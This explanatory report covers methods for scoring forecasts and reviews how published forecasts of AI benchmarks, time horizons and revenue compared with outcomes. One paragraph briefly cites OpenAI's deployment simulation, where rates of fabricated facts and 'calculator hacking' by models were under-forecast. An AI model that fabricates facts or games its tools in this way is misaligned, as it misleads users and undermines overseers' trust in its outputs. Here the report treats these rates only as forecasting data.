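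For a continuous outcome, the log score uses the probability density at the observed value. It can severely penalise a curve of the wrong shape, as Lee and colleagues' results show. On the curves that fall, rise and fall again, a Bayesian fit limited to a simple power law had a central error less than four times that of the prior-fitted network (12.1% against 3.4%). Its average log score was −10.6, against 2.6 for the network, which means that it gave the outcomes a density about 500,000 times lower, as a geometric average. The fit allowed for uncertainty in the power law's constants but not in the shape of the curve, which was wrong.

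Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, is easier to interpret and should match the stated confidence. Checking this takes many forecasts, because 20 independent intervals at 80% confidence can easily contain anything from 13 to 19 outcomes. Useless forecasts can also have the right coverage. A forecaster could reach 80% by giving infinitely wide intervals for four questions in five and an extremely narrow one for the fifth. The interval score prevents this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for misses. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest limit. The resulting score equals ten times the sum of the pinball losses at the 10% and 90% quantiles.

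Errors in forecasting rates of misbehaviour need to be measured as the ratio between the forecast and observed rates, because these rates can differ from one behaviour to another by factors of hundreds. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the forecast for fabricated facts was too low by 195 cases per 100,000 replies, or a factor of 2.5, while the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by only 33 cases, but a factor of 21. A developer who wants to know whether a rare behaviour is about to become common needs the ratio, although it can't be used when either rate is zero.

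### Allowing for a wrong curve or a break

Forecasters can allow for a wrong functional form by averaging the forecasts of several models. The variance of the combined forecast is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their central forecasts. Suppose three curves predict time horizons of 20, 40 and 80 hours, each with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The variance within each is 0.25 and the variance between them is 0.67, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.67), or nearly one doubling, which is almost twice that of any single curve.

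Lee and colleagues' experiments support this approach. On the image curves, two networks, each trained on a different formula, had typical errors of 6.4% and 5.0%, while a network trained on both formulas had an error of 3.8%. Adding breaks to the training curves reduced this to 3.2%, and adding rises reduced it to 2.8%. But on the simpler language curves, adding rises increased the error from 1.5% to 1.9%. Averaging works only if the set contains something close to the true curve. It also depends on the weights, and past data may not show which weights are best. For example, the four growth shapes fitted to METR's record had similar scores but very different forecasts.

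A forecaster can also widen an interval by judgement, and the best-supported way is to use the method's past record. If a method's 95% intervals have contained only 80% of outcomes, and its errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals should be about 1.5 times as wide (1.96 ÷ 1.28). This is a rough form of conformal prediction and fails under the same conditions.

A forecaster can allow for a break that is not in the record only by estimating how likely it is and how large it would be. Suppose the best horizon is 10 hours and doubles every 4 months, and the forecast for a year ahead has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The central forecast is then 80 hours and the 10th percentile is 51. If there is also a 10% chance that growth slows immediately to one doubling every 7 months, the 10th percentile falls to about 41 hours. If the chance is 25%, it falls to about 30. This lower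 limit then depends more on the assumed chance of a break than on the scatter of past models.

The data are consistent with a wide range of estimates for the chance of a break. If a six-year record contains two breaks, and breaks occur at random at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.04 to 1.2 a year. The chance of at least one break in the next year could then be anywhere from 4% to 70%. Knowing what causes breaks can narrow this range, for example if a developer is known to be changing its training method or running short of fresh text. The final figure is still largely a judgement, so a forecaster should state it separately from the interval that the data support.

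## How accurate have published forecasts been?

Few published AI forecasts have both stated probabilities and known outcomes. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. We can't tell from this 48% hit rate whether the writers were too cautious or overconfident without knowing how likely they thought each event was. They would have been too cautious if they thought each event 20% likely, but overconfident if they thought it 80% likely.

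Experts surveyed in 2016 gave probabilities for a range of AI milestones. A blog post from Rethink Priorities gives their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The score was 0.19 until the writer reconsidered whether AI had reached two of the milestones, which removed a third of the experts' advantage over always answering 50%.

### The 2021 contest

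In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest on the platform Hypermind, where professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9% at the time.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
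| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Recognising deliberately distorted images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, while the other two results were within the plausible range. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution could be, but that explains only part of the miss. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid separately, had no such limit, yet 50.3% on MATH was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

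The MATH outcome depended on one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Google published the result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly luck, but the forecasters were still wrong to give such a jump almost no probability.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. Steinhardt registered his forecasts in July 2022, and the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH (69.6%) and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's range contained the MATH result but again missed the MMLU result by a wide margin.

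According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its larger 2022 tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, to answer 172 questions. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the top MATH score in 2024 was 55%, and the top score passed that level a year early. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test.

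### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most detailed record for a single year comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and that all questions were optional. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey period.

Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the results, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. The respondents were therefore likely to expect fast progress.

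The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
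| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. The largest miss was on Cybench, where many respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to approach the benchmark's ceiling within the year, but progress was slower.

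The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is partly a coincidence. The median of forecasts made before o3 was about 30% too low and the median of those made after it was about 10% too high, so combining the two groups cancelled much of the error. The starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI, whereas Epoch AI measured the outcome, and Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%. The outcome was also distorted by the benchmark's many faulty problems, which Epoch AI had not yet corrected.

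Two other outcomes are only approximate. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so by December the test differed from the one respondents had made forecasts about.

On average across the seven questions, 77% of intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because everyone who answered a question was judged against the same outcome. Fewer than 40% of respondents to each question gave a valid interval. The figure for OSWorld may be out of date, because Epoch AI changed the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

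The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge skill, and the ratings depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what its models can do.

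### Expert panels

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts, whom it surveys roughly monthly alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey that closed on 20 December, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

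The forecast was clearly too low, but the measurement is weak evidence about how much the underlying ability had grown. A reader noted in a comment on the institute's post that the score represents 5 correct answers out of 15. The Wilson interval is about 15% to 58%, with a lower end close to the experts' forecast. The previous leading models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones.

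A later survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked for predictions of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

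The experts' figure almost exactly matches a seven-month doubling time, which would take 1.5 hours to about 3.4 in the eight months to December. A four-month doubling time would give about 6.4 hours. Over a longer period, the experts expected slower growth than either trend implies. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, whereas at a seven-month doubling time it would get there in about September 2027. Either they expected progress to slow, or they didn't extrapolate the trend.

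### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group reported that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

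The 65% figure depends on how the group weighted its predictions. The group averaged over categories because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, which is less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 104% as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 66% as fast as in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

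Assessments from late 2026 also disagree. METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz considers several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario has AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, but METR's figure measures how much faster capabilities are improving for any reason, so the two aren't directly comparable. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% time horizons are 111 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 114 times Google's.

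The scenario's time-horizon forecast is probably too fast for 2026. Its central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week. If that is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the 80% horizon is even shorter.

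### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. Her forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, including a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year.

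Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile, median and 80th percentile were 15, 24 and 40 hours. Over the roughly 13 months from that model's release to the end of the year, these correspond to doubling times of about 8, 5.6 and 4.3 months. If the horizon had continued to double every four months, it would have exceeded her 80th percentile.

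The starting level was uncertain too. On the task suite then in use, METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was about 21 hours, or 4.4 times the estimate. The data thus barely ruled out that an existing model had already reached Cotra's median for the end of the year.

After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, the median forecast could be right only if horizons doubled just once in the next ten months. Cotra did not take that figure literally, but noted that the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Agents had also completed some precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months. In March she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

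Later measurements suggest that Cotra's January median was too low and her March guess may be too high. The working week reported in November is about 40 hours, which matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast. Going from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five more months at the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal gives. The November figures come from a changed task suite, so they aren't fully comparable with the series Cotra was forecasting.

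Another forecast from the same day has been more accurate. Cotra predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by adding about a year of growth, at 15.5 points a year, to the existing record of 154. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Cotra thought 169 would correspond to roughly 80% to 85% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier, but on the corrected version of the benchmark, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

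Cotra also named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by December and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August she scored them on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. Of the easier tasks, AI had clearly completed two (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad) and probably a third (making a simple visual novel). Of the harder ones, AI had come close only on publishable mathematics research. It had solved open problems but might not be able to write the paper unaided.

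Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Yet her probabilities imply about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones by December, and the August count was still compatible with that. If a milestone arrives early, its expected date was too late, but the probability for the end of the year was not necessarily too low.

### Scoring a forecast against an uncertain outcome

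Suppose METR's best estimate for the strongest model at the end of 2026 is 40 hours, with an interval from 20 to 80 hours. Cotra's January forecast had a median of 24 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.85 doublings. For comparison, we can treat the March guess as a forecast with a median of 100 hours and the same standard deviation.

The forecast whose median is closer to the outcome on a logarithmic scale then gets the higher log score. The two forecasts score equally at √(24 × 100), or about 49 hours. If the true horizon is 20 hours, the January forecast gave it about 40 times the probability density of the March forecast. If it is 80 hours, the March forecast gave it 7.5 times the density of the January forecast. We can't tell from the measurement which forecast was better, because the measurement's interval includes values on both sides of 49 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3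 to 66 hours, does too.

One solution is to score forecasts against the published estimate, which Cotra's question asked about, instead of the true horizon. Forecasts must then allow for measurement noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of one doubling, a range of 15 to 40 hours for the true horizon widens to about 11 to 52 hours for the published estimate.

The question was also about the longest reported horizon, which tends to be an overestimate because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. If three models had the same true horizon and independent, typical errors of a factor of two, the highest estimate would typically be about 1.8 times too high. METR's errors are partly shared between models, so the effect is smaller. The longest reported horizon also depends on which models METR chooses to test. As of its May update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5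 among the models without a measurement.

METR staff expected some of these difficulties. In an informal poll, about a dozen of them gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. But they gave only about a 60% chance that METR would report a comparable figure at all.

A forecast can also become partly untestable when a model reaches the limit of the test. In April, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of 16 hours from the relation between general capability scores and time horizons in earlier models. When METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart a month later, 16 hours was also the most it could reliably measure. The result could therefore have shown that the forecast was much too high, but not that it was much too low.

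### What the errors reveal

If forecasters had the right trend and missed only because of noise, some forecasts should be too high and others too low, so errors mostly in one direction suggest that they misjudged the trend. The expert panels' errors suggest this, since their forecasts were too low for MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and LiveCodeBench Pro. The AI Digest respondents are harder to classify. Four of their five benchmark medians were too low, but two of those misses were tiny, and if high and low misses were equally likely, at least four of five would be low 19% of the time.

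Even that calculation treats the benchmarks as independent, but their scores tend to rise together because the same new models and training methods improve all of them. If the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A single development, such as reasoning models, could push every outcome above its forecast, so agreement between several benchmarks is weak evidence of a general bias.

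The direction of the errors also depends on who is forecasting. In 2025, people who expected rapid progress were often too optimistic. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the case for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, when the best model's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours only six months later. Cotra's benchmark forecasts were mostly too high for 2025, but her time-horizon forecast was too low for 2026. A change in the pace of progress could explain that reversal, which a fixed personal bias wouldn't produce.

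The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Forecasting contests favour benchmarks on which AI still has room to improve, so they leave out many abilities that change slowly or are hard to score. In Steinhardt's contest, progress fell short of the forecast only on the one question about robustness. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. With different questions, the same forecasters could have looked too optimistic.

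Errors in both directions need not be random, either. The AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench, but many based the first forecast on an assumed regularity in how benchmarks approach their ceilings and the second on an assumed regularity in what developers would publish. The errors from these assumptions partly cancel in an average.

A better test is to correct a forecast's inputs and see how much of the error remains. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the December total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applied to Epoch AI's estimate, that factor gives $21.8 billion, while the outcome was $30.4 billion. If respondents made their forecasts by multiplying the starting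 figure by an expected growth factor, outdated data account for about half of the error on a logarithmic scale, and faster growth than forecast accounts for the other half.

*AI 2027* made a similar error about how much AI was speeding up software research. The AI Futures Project explains that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR's trial, which found that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers, had not yet appeared. The project's estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Progress can therefore be most of a year behind the forecast even if the predicted growth rate was right.
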